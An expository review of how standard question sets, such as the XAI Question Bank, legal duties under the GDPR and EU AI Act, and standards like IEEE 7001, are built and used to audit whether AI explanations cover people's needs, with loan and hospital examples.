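# Standard question sets for checking explanations, and how to measure whether they cover what people need explained

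## Explanation needs, question sets and three meanings of "complete"

People who use an AI system, or are affected by its decisions, often want parts of it explained. They may ask why it gave a particular result, what data it used, or what would have changed the outcome. Designers and auditors who check whether a system's explanations address such questions often use a question set, a fixed list of questions written in advance. One example is the XAI (explainable AI) Question Bank, from Liao, Gruen and Miller's *Questioning the AI* (2020). A question set is useful only to the extent that it matches what people want to know, and finding out how well it does requires measurement.

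Lists like these are much older than current AI. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, whose text dates from 1977, Scott, Clancey and colleagues named nine kinds of explanation that an expert system (a program built from hand-written rules) should be able to give. They said of their own medical program, MYCIN, that they "tried to anticipate all types of questions a user might ask". Silveira, Barbosa and de Souza, in *Designing online help systems for reflective users*, later organised software help around stock questions such as "What's this?" and "Why doesn't it?".

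### Explanations as answers

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, but also allows answers to "what" and "how" questions. He adds that why-questions contain a contrast, because people want to know why one thing happened instead of another. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan on the advice of a scoring system, and she asks, "Why did you refuse me?" The same question could reflect different gaps in her knowledge. She may mean "instead of approving me", in which case a list of the factors that lowered her score would be enough. She may also mean "instead of refusing my sister, who earns less", and then that list would not help much.

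That gap is the explanation need, something a person does not know about a system and wants to know, whether or not they phrase it as a question. In *Explanation Needs in App Reviews*, Unterbusch, Sadeghi and colleagues (2023) define it formally as a case where a person A has incomplete knowledge about an aspect X of a system S in a context C, and requests from some entity E information I that allows A to understand X. In the loan example, A is the applicant, S is the scoring system, X might be the weight it gives to late payments, and C is the arrival of the refusal letter. E does not have to be the system itself and can be a web page or a bank clerk.

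People often need an explanation but do not ask for one, so Droste, Deters and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*, sorted the needs they found in survey answers into explicit, implicit and unspecific. "Which of my debts counted against me?" would be explicit. "I have never missed a payment, so this makes no sense" would be implicit, because the applicant clearly needs an explanation but has not asked for one. "I have a lot of questions about this" would be unspecific, because the applicant needs something explained but we cannot tell what.

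Unterbusch and colleagues use a narrower definition. They require the user to raise a question or express a need for an explanation, and they exclude rhetorical questions and requests for action. An applicant who writes only "Please look at my file again" therefore has no explanation need under their rule. The boundary is still not sharp, since one of their own examples contains no question, only a user's report that a credit score rose ten points and then fell seven, and that this doesn't make sense.

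A question set has two levels. A question category is a broad type, such as "Why" or "Performance". A question form is one specific question within a category, however it is worded. Liao and colleagues treated "how was the data created" and "where did the data come from" as one form because both are about the source of the training data. "What is the sample size" is another form in the same category. At the bank, "Why did you refuse me?" and "What made you turn me down?" would be one form under "Why", and "Why did my sister get the loan?" would be another. "How often is the system wrong?" belongs under "Performance". Banks could show such a list to applicants directly. *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021) describes a prototype of this kind, in which a fictional applicant named Mary learns that the bank has denied her loan and can then open a list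 of archetypal questions with answers.

The alternative to a list is open elicitation, which means collecting people's needs without showing them any questions to choose from. Droste and colleagues chose this method because earlier researchers had noticed that people tend to say yes when asked whether they would like an explanation. Their survey asked 84 people about the three pieces of software they had used most recently, and about what had frustrated or confused them. Similarly, an interviewer working for the bank would ask the applicant what she thought when she read the letter, and what puzzled her. If the interviewer instead asks "Would you like to know where we got your data?", she may well say yes, and nobody can tell afterwards whether she had the need before she heard the question.

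### One result or the whole system

A local explanation concerns one result, for example that an application failed mainly because of two late payments. A global explanation describes how the system works across all cases, such as that late payments lower scores more than anything else. Neither can replace the other, because the factor that matters most over a million applications may have played no part in a particular one.

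People do sometimes read a local explanation as a global one. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without machine-learning training about an AI system that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. They saw three local explanations for one applicant, "Alex", who had a score of 31. One showed how much each factor had contributed to the score. Another, a counterfactual explanation, gave the smallest set of changes that would lead to a different outcome. The third was a set of curves showing how Alex's score would change if a single factor rose or fell. All nine participants assumed that the trends in Alex's curves also held for other applicants, which the curves cannot establish. One participant later saw a global ranking of factors that differed from the local one and found the difference "very confusing".

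The sample is tiny, but the mistake matters for anyone who counts answers. An applicant who has read a good local explanation may believe that she now knows how the bank's system treats everybody, and so never ask about that. A local question can also lead to a global one. In Miller's imagined dialogue, a person asks why a program labelled an image as a spider, hears that the animal has eight legs, and then asks how the program knows that spiders have eight legs. The answer lies in the training data and applies to every spider image the program is given.

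### What "complete" can claim

*Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues, 2024) describes a proposal from several earlier works to compile the set of all possible questions about a system and call an explanation complete if it can address every one. This combines claims that need separate evidence. One is that the set contains every need people have, and another is that the explanation answers every question in the set. Anyone who believes the set is finished also needs a reason to think that no unvoiced needs remain, meaning needs that nobody has yet expressed to the people compiling the set.

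Suppose the bank's refused applicants have exactly four needs between them: to know which factors counted, what they could change, where the bank got its data, and whether other lenders will see the refusal. The table gives three situations the bank could be in. In each, one claim of completeness is true and the other two are false.

| Questions in the bank's set | Questions the refusal letter answers | Needs applicants have voiced so far | The one claim that holds |
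|---|---|---|---|
| Factors, changes, data, other lenders | Factors, changes | Factors, changes, data | The set contains every need |
| Factors, changes | Factors, changes | Factors, changes, data | The letter answers every question in the set |
| Factors, changes, data | Factors | Factors, changes, data, other lenders | No unvoiced needs remain |

In the top row, the set includes a need that no applicant has mentioned, which can easily happen if one of the bank's lawyers thought of it. The set would then be complete, but the bank could not know that. In the bottom row, applicants have mentioned every need in the interviews, but the set is incomplete because nobody has since added the question about other lenders.

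The middle row is the case to watch for in practice, because a short question set is easy to answer in full. Xuan and colleagues asked participants four questions: which three factors had the biggest impact on Alex's score, whether a given factor had helped or hurt, whether raising it would raise the score, and what Alex could change to reach 50. The factor contributions properly answer two of these, the counterfactual explanation one, and the curves two, so a screen showing all three would score four out of four. But none of the questions covers where the data came from or how often the model is wrong (it was right 73% of the time), and a refused applicant could reasonably care about both. Xuan and colleagues chose the questions for an experiment on misunderstanding and never offered them as a full list, so the gap is not a fault in their work, though it would be in an audit that reported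 only the score.

Liao and colleagues say their question bank cannot offer a complete analysis of what users need, because they gathered user questions through designers rather than from end users. Labarta and colleagues add that general questions have to be translated into the terms of a particular application, and people will translate them differently. For a lender's system, "What data does the system use?" could refer to the applicant's own credit file or to the years of old loans on which the developers trained the model, so two auditors with the same list could check different things.

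Unvoiced needs are the hardest to identify, and some stay unvoiced even when people are free to ask anything. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) gave each of 24 people with little knowledge of AI half an hour to ask whatever they liked about a system that might affect them, either an algorithm that predicts job-seekers' chances of employment or a health wristband for older people. At the end, several participants said they had not understood everything relevant but could not say what was missing, gaps that Schmude and colleagues call "blind spots". Statistical methods can estimate how many needs a round of interviews left unrecorded, but only from the needs that were recorded.

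The word has another meaning in technical writing on explainable AI. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) defines completeness as the extent to which an explanation covers the underlying predictive model, that is, how well it generalises beyond the case at hand. A document setting out the bank's entire scoring formula could do very well on that measure without telling the applicant whether other lenders will see the refusal.

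Completeness in any of these senses does not mean giving each person everything. Miller's survey of the social sciences found that people rarely, if ever, expect to be told the whole cause of an event. They expect one or two selected causes. The bank has to consider everyone's questions, but the applicant wants an answer to her own.

### A share of what?

Two different percentages measure degrees of completeness. Question-set coverage is the share of people's explanation needs that match some question in the set. Answer coverage is the share of the questions in the set that a given explanation or system answers. In the middle row of the table, answer coverage is 100% but question-set coverage is 50%, because the set matches only two of the four needs. The denominator of answer coverage is a fixed list of questions, whereas for question-set coverage somebody has to decide which needs to include.

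A question set's coverage depends on whose needs are counted. *Creation of User Friendly Datasets* (2019), a case study of loan denials, points out that an explanation such as "this person resembles another person who was also denied" might help an AI scientist validate the model, while the applicant wants to know why she was denied and perhaps how to get a loan next time. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) takes five groups with different requirements from a transparency standard, IEEE P7001: end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with expert witnesses. Suppose a question set matches 18 of 20 needs voiced by a bank's analysts and 8 of 20 voiced by refused applicants. Its coverage is 90% for the analysts, 40% for the applicants and 65% for both groups together. All three figures are correct, so a bank that reports only one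 is choosing for the reader whose needs to count.

The method of collection also determines whose needs are included. Unterbusch and colleagues, who studied app reviews, argue that people write them voluntarily, about whatever matters to them. Droste and colleagues reply that people write reviews only when they are quite frustrated, so reviews miss minor confusion. Both points seem right, so a coverage figure based on reviews applies to the needs of people frustrated enough to write one.

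What people need explained also depends on when they are using the system. The designers whom Liao and colleagues interviewed expected questions about training data and output mostly when people were starting out with a system, and questions about a single prediction after something surprising. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) makes a similar point about a system's life cycle. Developers want help with debugging early on, end users want reasons for individual decisions, and auditors may want evidence about the system gathered over time. Someone thinking of applying for a loan might ask what the bank will look at. If she is refused, she might ask why, and six months later, before reapplying, she might ask whether the rules have changed. Interviews held only on the day of refusal would miss the first and last of these questions, so a question set checked against them would seem to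 cover more or less of what people need than it really does, depending on which questions it included.

Level of detail distorts coverage results as much as either of these, and it is harder to spot. An auditor who compares needs with categories will mark "Why did a payment that was two days late count against me?" as covered because it matches the category "Why", but one who compares it with specific question forms may find no match.

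Coverage also depends on the unit of counting. Obaidi, Herrmann and Schneider (2026), in *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews*, counted 3,298 needs in the 2,185 app reviews where coders had found any, because 786 of the reviews contained more than one. A question set that matched exactly one need in each review would cover 100% of the reviews but 66% of the needs. In 728 of the reviews, the needs were only implicit, so a rule that admitted only explicit needs would remove a third of the reviews before coverage was measured.

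Even with a fixed rule, people can disagree about what counts as an explanation need. In the study by Unterbusch and colleagues, one coder read 1,730 reviews and marked 130 as containing an explanation need. Two more coders reviewed those 130, and 77 remained after several rounds of discussion.

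## Where the standard questions come from

Some writers of question sets start with existing explanation methods and work out which questions each could answer. Others collect questions from users or derive them from laws and technical standards. A few turn to linguistics, as the makers of the loan prototype did for their archetypal questions. The starting point largely determines which needs the finished set can cover.

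### From methods to questions

Liao and colleagues started from existing explainable AI methods and limited the first version of the XAI Question Bank to questions those methods could address. They needed cards to show designers in interviews, and they wanted the cards to represent what explainable AI could do at the time.

Liao and colleagues began by reading surveys of the technical literature and listing nine explanation methods. Some describe the whole model, for instance by ranking its features (the information it uses, such as income or late payments) by weight. Others explain a single prediction, show how a prediction would change if the input changed, or present similar cases as examples. They ignored differences that matter mainly to data scientists, such as how complex the underlying model is, and kept those a user would notice. For example, a set of rules looks very different from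 a ranking of features, whichever algorithm produced it.

Next they matched each method to the types of question it could answer. They based the types mainly on earlier work by Lim and Dey, who had sorted users' questions about context-aware applications (software that reacts to its surroundings). They kept four of Lim and Dey's types, How, Why, Why not and What if, and added two more that the methods could answer. "How to be that" questions are about what changes, usually the smallest ones, would produce a different result. An applicant whom a lender has refused would ask this. "How to still be this" questions are about how much could change without affecting the result, which a borrower who has just been approved might ask if they are thinking of working fewer hours.

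One explanation method can answer several types of question. A counterfactual example, such as a nearly identical applicant whom the system approved, addresses "Why", "Why not" and "How to be that". Some matches between methods and questions hold only part of the time. A simple decision tree that approximates a complicated model can often show why the model refused a particular applicant, but the approximation may not hold in that applicant's case. Four other experts in the field reviewed the whole mapping.

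Methods of this kind do not supply plain facts about a system, such as the source of its training data. Liao and colleagues took a broad view of explainability and added three more categories for such facts, Input, Output and Performance, which made nine. They wrote a leading question and two or three further examples for each. Then they interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM, and added the new question forms that came up, five of which fitted none of the nine categories and went under "Others". (They also checked the categories against 170 user questions from the interviews.)

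A year later, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) paired each category with suggested ways to answer its questions. The table shows those suggestions, sample questions, and the number of questions each category has in the copy of the list that Schmude and colleagues printed.

| Category | Sample question | Number of questions | Suggested kind of answer |
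|---|---|---|---|
| Input | What is the source of the data? | 7 | Documentation of the training data |
| Output | What does the system output mean? | 5 | A description of what the system produces and how to use it |
| Performance | How often does the system make mistakes? | 6 | Accuracy figures, uncertainty, known limitations |
| How (global) | What features does the system consider? | 10 | Features ranked by overall impact, or general rules |
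| Why | Why is this instance given this prediction? | 3 | The main features behind the result, or similar cases |
| Why not | Why is this instance predicted P instead of Q? | 3 | What would have to differ for the alternative result |
| What if | What would the system predict for a different instance? | 3 | The prediction after the change the user asks about |
| How to be that | How should this instance change to get a different prediction? | 3 | Features to change, or close cases with another result |
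| How to still be this | What is the scope of change permitted to still get the same prediction? | 4 | Ranges or rules within which the result holds |
| Others | What are the results of other people using the system? | 5 | None suggested |

An "instance" is one case, such as a loan application, and a "prediction" is whatever the system outputs for that case, such as a score, a classification or a recommendation. These terms come from supervised machine learning, in which developers train a model on labelled past cases. The 2021 guide covers only such systems and warns that others may raise new categories of question.

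The number of questions in the Question Bank depends on the version. Schmude and colleagues print 49, while Shen and Huang (2021), in *Explaining the Road Not Taken*, count 43. The whole difference is under How (global), where Shen and Huang have four questions and Schmude and colleagues have ten, including "How does it weigh different features?" and "What rules does it use?". Anyone who reports answer coverage for the Question Bank should therefore state which version they used and how many questions it has. An explanation that answered every question except those under How (global) would score 80% on the longer list and 91% on the shorter one.

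### What the methods left out

Liao and colleagues wrote of their first version, "We do not claim the exhaustiveness of this list", but considered it sufficient for prompting discussion in interviews. However, they also suggested that product teams could go through the categories and check whether they had addressed each one. The 2021 guide recommends the Question Bank as a checklist for designers who have little access to users and so are the least able to notice what it is missing.

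The influence of the methods shows in how the questions are distributed. Ten of the 49 fall under What if, How to be that and How to still be this. The IBM practitioners ranked this group low and could recall only three such questions from users. They ranked Why and Why not near the top, and these questions came up for every product, but the two categories together have only six questions. The number of questions in a category is therefore a poor guide to how often people ask them.

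Liao and colleagues fairly reply that few commercial products offered counterfactual explanations at the time, and that people may start asking for a type of explanation once they know it exists. Several practitioners saw uses for counterfactual explanations as soon as they saw the card. One imagined supply chain managers trying out different scenarios before making a decision. A list based on methods can therefore include a useful question that nobody would have thought to ask and that a list drawn purely from past requests would lack.

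The questions practitioners added, based on what users had asked, were largely about a system's limits. Under Input, users asked about the sample's size and possible biases. Under Output, they asked what the system could do and how its results affected other parts of a larger system. Under Performance, a typical question was whether the system was good enough for a particular purpose, which an accuracy figure alone does not settle.

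Even where a suitable method existed, it didn't fully meet users' needs. Most techniques for How (global) try to convey a model's overall logic, but many users only wanted to know the top features, or whether the system used a certain feature at all. For Why not questions, the tools mostly answered Why instead. One practitioner working on a tool for managing sales stock had tried a popular method that lists the features behind one prediction. It could attribute a poor sales forecast for a pair of jeans to their boot cut, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have done better.

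Shen and Huang provide a rough check on how closely the questions follow the methods. They collected 218 papers on explaining language-processing models, published between 2015 and 2020, and sorted the explanations into 12 forms, such as highlighted words or extracted rules. They found no form that could answer 18 of the 43 questions, though they thought ordinary documentation could answer eight of those. Seventeen of the 18 belong to Input, Output, Performance or Others, the parts of the Question Bank that did not come from the matching exercise. The other asks what kind of algorithm the system uses.

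However, a question that some technique can answer may still go unanswered in practice. Shen and Huang estimate that about 75% of the 218 papers used a form of explanation that could address why an instance received its prediction, while less than 1% used one that could address why it received P instead of Q. Only three papers dealt with counterfactual explanations. These figures are old and describe research papers, so they don't measure how well current products do, but they show that "existing methods" can mean anything from a standard tool to a few experiments.

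Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, object to the principle used to select the Question Bank's questions. Liao and colleagues had noted that some usability guidelines for AI were relevant to explainability but gave designers no practical way to act on them. Sipos and colleagues think this is why the Question Bank has no questions about a system's interface, and they argue that a need counts whether or not anybody knows how to satisfy it. This seems right for a checklist of needs. The narrower selection was reasonable for a set of interview cards about the uses of current techniques, but it becomes a problem when people use the cards as a checklist of needs.

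### From users to questions

According to Liao and colleagues, Lim and Dey first crowdsourced questions about scenarios involving context-aware applications, then sorted them into what they called intelligibility types. For example, the owner of a phone that silences itself when she walks into a meeting might ask what it had sensed (Input), what it can do (Output), why it went silent, why it did not do so yesterday, how it decides, or what it would do if she left the room. Lim and Dey also had a "what else" type and two types they called non-functional, certainty and control. The owner might ask how certain the detection of the meeting was (certainty) and how to stop the phone from silencing itself (control).

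When Liao and colleagues adapted the types to machine learning, they did not give "what else", certainty or control its own category in the Question Bank. Certainty fits loosely under Performance, but all six questions there are about the system in general, not the certainty of the particular result the user is looking at. The closest question to control is probably "How to improve the system?", which came from the interviews and is listed under Others. Sipos and colleagues later watched art historians use an image search tool and had to add two questions about the effect of settings that users can change, which is close to what Lim and Dey called control.

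"Input" also changed its meaning. For the phone, it meant whatever the sensors had just picked up, but in the Question Bank it means the data developers used to train the model. A refused applicant who asks "What did you know about me?" is asking about input in the older sense, so her question does not belong in the Question Bank's Input category.

Unlike the methods-based approach, crowdsourced scenarios limit people to asking about situations that researchers describe to them, and people have nothing at stake in the answers. Droste and colleagues avoided this by asking 84 people about software they had actually used. The respondents named 252 pieces of software, mostly everyday products such as messaging apps, email programs and streaming services. The researchers found 315 explanation needs in the answers and built a taxonomy from them, with five main categories and 11 subcategories.

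| Category | Needs | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 159 | 50.5% | How to sort incoming emails into folders automatically |
| System behaviour | 95 | 30.2% | Why the user could not see events in a shared calendar |
| Domain knowledge | 27 | 8.6% | What a setting called "experimental sharpening" means |
| Privacy and security | 23 | 7.3% | Which personal data the system stores |
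| User interface | 11 | 3.5% | Why some functions had moved after an update |

Half of the needs concern how to operate the software, find things in it or learn to use it, and the Question Bank has no category for these. It also has no question about how a system stores or protects the user's own data. The needs and the Question Bank overlap mostly in system behaviour, where only 15 of the 315 needs concern algorithms and their outputs, the usual subject of explainable AI. That figure somewhat understates the overlap, because another 50 needs concern unexpected behaviour, and many of those would match Why or Why not, as the calendar example matches Why not.

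These percentages may not hold for AI systems. Most of the software in the survey was not AI in any sense that mattered to its users, and someone who receives a refusal letter has no software to operate. The mix of needs varied widely even among everyday products. Interaction made up 75% of the needs for productivity and creativity software, 44% for communication software, and 20% for systems software such as password managers, though the last figure comes from only ten needs. Droste and colleagues recruited respondents through networking sites such as LinkedIn and their institution's noticeboard, so a different group might have produced a different mix.

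Droste and colleagues report that their taxonomy accommodated all of the explicit and implicit needs. This is weak evidence that it covers what people need explained, because they derived the categories from the same needs. A better test would apply the taxonomy to needs from people who had no part in creating it. Their coders agreed well, with kappa values between 0.74 and 0.87, but high kappa only shows that different people sort the same items in the same way.

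Taxonomies built from users' words can differ depending on what the researchers want to know. Unterbusch and colleagues, working from app reviews, separated cases where the user lacked only an explanation from cases where the user also had another problem. An explanation will not repair a crash, for example, though it may make the crash less frustrating. Droste and colleagues sorted needs by subject and put crashes under system behaviour. Sorting by subject is more useful to an auditor deciding which topics to cover, while the distinction Unterbusch and colleagues drew is more useful to a company deciding whether to write an explanation or fix the product.

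### From legal duties to questions

A law can require an organisation to give people certain information. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, applies to automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It entitles the person concerned to know that such a decision exists, to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved", and to learn the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. The quoted phrase is vague enough that two experts could turn it into very different lists of questions.

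That nearly happened in the case behind the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her creditworthiness too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. A court in Vienna asked an expert what information the company had to give her. The expert listed the personal data used for each factor, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company was also to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule over about a year, so that she could verify this information.

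A specialist could use the expert's list to recalculate the score, but the Court of Justice required an explanation that the customer could understand. It held that she has a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula or a description of every step would not satisfy this. The main purpose of the right is to let her give her point of view and contest the decision. The Court added that it might be enough to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used and how it used them.

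The judgment calls for an answer to the Question Bank's "Why" and parts of its "How", and offers "What if" or "How to be that" as a possible way of giving it. It does not mention how often the scoring is wrong. An applicant may have other questions, and neighbouring points of the same article entitle her to know who receives her data and, if the lender did not collect the data from her, what it knows about their source. A question set based on point (h) alone would leave these out.

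Even a question that the law covers may not get a full answer. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must submit the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. An auditor needs a way to record that an answer exists but the applicant has not received it.

The EU AI Act adds questions for two audiences. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Developers must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight arrangements, and, where appropriate, its training data. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions based on a high-risk system a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements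 of the decision. For example, a lender's staff would receive the system's error rate under Article 13, but Article 86 does not mention giving it to a refused applicant.

As of December 2026, Article 13 does not yet apply. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 13, will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

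It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. It is in a different chapter, which the Act originally set to start on 2 August 2026, so the postponement of Chapter III does not cover it directly. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A lender could argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 before December 2027, so an auditor should not treat the matter as settled.

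### Standards and self-assessment lists

Technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The IEEE's transparency standard, 7001, has a separate scale for each of five stakeholder groups. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, which proposes a more detailed form for assessing transparency, summarises the scale for end users. Level 0 means no transparency. Level 1 requires general information about how the system works, including the data it uses where relevant, and level 2 requires the same information in interactive form. At level 3 users can ask why the system did something in a specific case, and at level 4 they can ask what it would do in a hypothetical one. Level 5 requires continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation.

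Only some of these levels correspond to questions. Moving from level 1 to level 2 changes how people get an answer but adds no new questions, and level 5 also concerns how answers are delivered. A higher level therefore does not necessarily mean greater answer coverage. The scale also ranks hypothetical questions above Why questions, but the practitioners at IBM considered Why questions more pressing.

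The EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) is a self-assessment for organisations that develop or use AI. Only two of its questions are about explanation. The first is "Did you explain the decision(s) of the AI system to the users?" The second asks whether the organisation continuously surveys users about whether they understand the decisions. A lender could answer yes to the first after sending a very poor letter, because the question doesn't specify what an explanation must contain. The second is valuable because it addresses whether the explanation worked, which no question in the XAI Question Bank does.

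ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international technical specification, describes approaches for meeting the explainability objectives of different groups over a system's life cycle. In that respect it is more like Liao and colleagues' mapping of methods than a checklist. It is harder to restate as user questions because someone would have to decide what each group's objectives imply.

The table compares the other legal and standards-based lists with the nine categories. Each entry paraphrases the source text as a question, and a dash means that nothing in the list clearly corresponds to that category.

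| Category | GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 86 | IEEE 7001 (end users) and ALTAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | – | What data did the developers train and test it on? (Art. 13) | What data does the system use? (IEEE, level 1) |
| Output | – | What is the system for, and how should we interpret its output? (Art. 13) | – |
| Performance | – | How accurate is it, and what are the known risks? (Art. 13) | – |
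| How (global) | What procedure and principles does the company apply? | – | How does the system work in general? (IEEE, levels 1 and 2) |
| Why | Which of my data led to this result, and how? | What were the main elements of the decision? (Art. 86) | Why did the system do that? (IEEE, level 3); Did you explain the decision? (ALTAI) |
| Why not | – | – | – |
| What if | Would different data about me have changed the result? | – | What would the system do if...? (IEEE, level 4) |
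| How to be that | – | – | – |
| How to still be this | – | – | – |
| No matching category | Was the decision automated? What will it mean for me? | What part did the system play in the decision? (Art. 86); How can people oversee it? (Art. 13) | Do users understand the decisions? (ALTAI) |

Some of the placements are debatable. The Court's remark about variations in a person's data could equally go beside "How to be that" if the lender uses such variations to tell an applicant what would have got her approved. "Why not" is empty because none of the texts mentions an alternative result. But a person who contests a refusal usually has one in mind, and a good answer under "Why" would address it.

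The legal lists mainly contribute the questions in the bottom row. A refused applicant may want to know whether a person or a machine decided, how much weight the score carried, and what the refusal will mean for her afterwards. Explanation methods do not help answer these questions, because the answers depend on how the lender uses the system. Someone who started from the methods would have had little reason to think of these questions, and Droste and colleagues' respondents were in a poor position to raise them because they were describing software they used themselves.

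Some of the lists borrow from each other, so a question that appears in several of them has not necessarily been confirmed by independent sources. Why and What if appear in some form in Lim and Dey's types, the Question Bank, IEEE 7001 and the Court's reading of the GDPR, but the Question Bank took both from Lim and Dey. The scoresheet took "How to be that" and "How to still be this" from the Question Bank. The Court derived its remark about variations separately, from the purpose of letting people contest decisions, so its agreement with the others counts for more.

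## How an audit with a question set works

In an audit with a question set, the auditor compares the questions with the explanations that people actually receive. The auditor names the people who need explanations and their tasks, selects and rewords the questions that apply to them, and looks for evidence that answers each one. Then the auditor marks each question answered, partly answered or not answered, and decides which gaps to fix and how. Marking is quick, and the result depends more on decisions the auditor makes beforehand. In the credit example below, those decisions raise the number of answered questions from one to five out of nine.

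### What to settle before marking

The auditor first has to decide whose questions count, because an answer that satisfies one person may be useless to another. In *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez propose an assessment form and tell its users to identify the stakeholders, their goals and the application's risks before filling it in. They point out that an elderly person with a domestic robot needs less information about how it works and what it does badly than an agency that certifies such robots.

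It helps to describe a typical member of each group. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation as information that helps such a representative understand something, in a particular context and for a particular goal. For a lender, the representative might be a refused applicant with no training in machine learning, who reads the decision at home and wants to know whether to contest it or apply again later. Once that description is written down, the auditor can't accept a technical chart as an answer merely because the lender's engineers can read it.

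The auditor also needs a rule for what counts as an answer. One workable rule is to mark a question "answered" if the information is where this person would look for it, in words they can understand, and covers the whole question. The mark is "partly" if the information is there but covers only part of the question, or describes a different model from the one that made the decision. Anything else is marked "not answered", with a note if the organisation has the information but is withholding it, for example as a trade secret. Other rules would work, but readers need to know which one the auditor used.

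Somebody then has to judge the answers, and the people who know the system best have reasons to judge them generously. Hogeschool Utrecht's *Checklist Explainable AI*, from a Dutch project on the financial sector, assigns one role to answer each question and another to approve the answer. For instance, the model developer works out what stakeholders might ask, and the model owner approves the result. This makes it easy to find out who is responsible for a careless answer. But the checklist gives no role to customers, though it lists them among the people who may need explanations, and a developer is poorly placed to judge whether an applicant would understand a refusal letter. Winikoff and colleagues add that developers may be reluctant to be open about the weak points that an auditor is looking for.

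### Collecting questions and rewording them

An auditor can take the questions from a standard list or collect them from users, as in the design process that Liao and colleagues published in 2021. In that process, designers first ask users what they want to know about the system, why they would ask it, and what a good answer would look like. They then group similar questions into categories and rank the categories. Next, designers and engineers match the top categories to explanation methods, using the guide that pairs each Question Bank category with ways to answer it. Finally, they build a design, check it against what users said they needed, and revise it. The process is meant for people building explanations, but an auditor can use its first two steps unchanged.

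In 2020, a team tried the process on a large hospital's system for predicting which patients are at risk of events such as an unplanned hospital stay. They interviewed nine doctors and research nurses and collected 54 questions, three to 12 from each person. All nine asked why a patient had a given risk, and six asked what they could do to reduce it. Five asked about the training data, and four asked about the system's performance. The team made these four categories its priorities.

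The team ranked categories by number of questions, which gives more weight to people who ask more. One participant, who had worked with AI a great deal, asked 12 of the 54 questions (22%). Counting the people who raised each category avoids this imbalance. The same participant asked which algorithm the system used and why the developers had chosen it, and neither question fell into a priority category.

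Translating what people said into the Question Bank's general forms was harder than the team expected. Clinicians spoke of "sensitivity and specificity" where the bank has questions about accuracy and mistakes, and they asked about a patient's other illnesses, medical history or fitness where the bank just has "Why". Some translations also lost part of the original question's meaning. The participant with 12 questions wanted to know what had been done for patients with the same risk profile who did well. Liao and colleagues filed this under "How to be that", the category for changes that would produce a different prediction. But a doctor who asks this wants to know which treatments worked, and a list of changes to the model's inputs doesn't show that.

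That loss showed up in the design. To answer "How to be that", the team chose the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM), an algorithm that looks for changes to a case that would alter the prediction. The first version listed the features whose change would most lower a patient's risk, including some that nobody can change, such as past visits to the emergency department. One participant had already warned of this in an interview: "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July." The engineers then stopped the algorithm from proposing unchangeable features, and the team linked many of the others to actions a clinician could take. For example, "Pneumonia risk" now linked to information about the vaccine and a way to order it.

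In their performance questions, participants asked about the system's limits, such as which kinds of patient it might get wrong more often. The engineers doubted that general statements about this would be reliable or useful, so the team compromised by displaying the model's confidence beside each prediction. The confidence display is useful, but it doesn't answer the question about limits, which an auditor should mark as partly answered at best. Liao and colleagues withheld the final system and the last round of user research for proprietary reasons, so the published case describes the process but not how well the finished explanations served the clinicians.

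Liao and colleagues suggest that designers who use the Question Bank as a checklist go through it with the few users they can reach, or within the team. They count 50 questions in it, while others have printed 43 and 49. An auditor who works this way has to reword the list's general questions as ones a user would ask, so that "How should this instance change to get a different prediction?" becomes "What would have to change for the bank to approve me?" In a second project, on crime analytics, users set up their own models and asked questions the list didn't cover, about the configuration process and what data a model needed.

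### Whether the answers are true

A system can answer every question on a list and still give false answers. Most question sets have no way to record this, but the scoresheet designed by Winikoff and colleagues does. The table covers the whole scoresheet.

| Part of the scoresheet | What the auditor records |
|---|---|
| Basic information | Whether the source code and training data are available, and whether there is access to the developers and to trusted experts in the field |
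| Reliability | Whether explanations match the system's real reasons (low, high or not applicable), and what steps ensure this |
| Global explanations | Whether there is adequate information on how the system works and how well it works |
| Local explanations | Whether they can suit the individual, are interactive, and include the system's confidence and how far the explanation generalises |
| Concepts | What the explanations refer to, such as examples, features, beliefs, goals, actions or values |
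| Question types | For the past and the future: what happened or will happen, why, why not, and why one thing rather than another. For hypothetical cases: "what if", "how to be" and "how to still be" |
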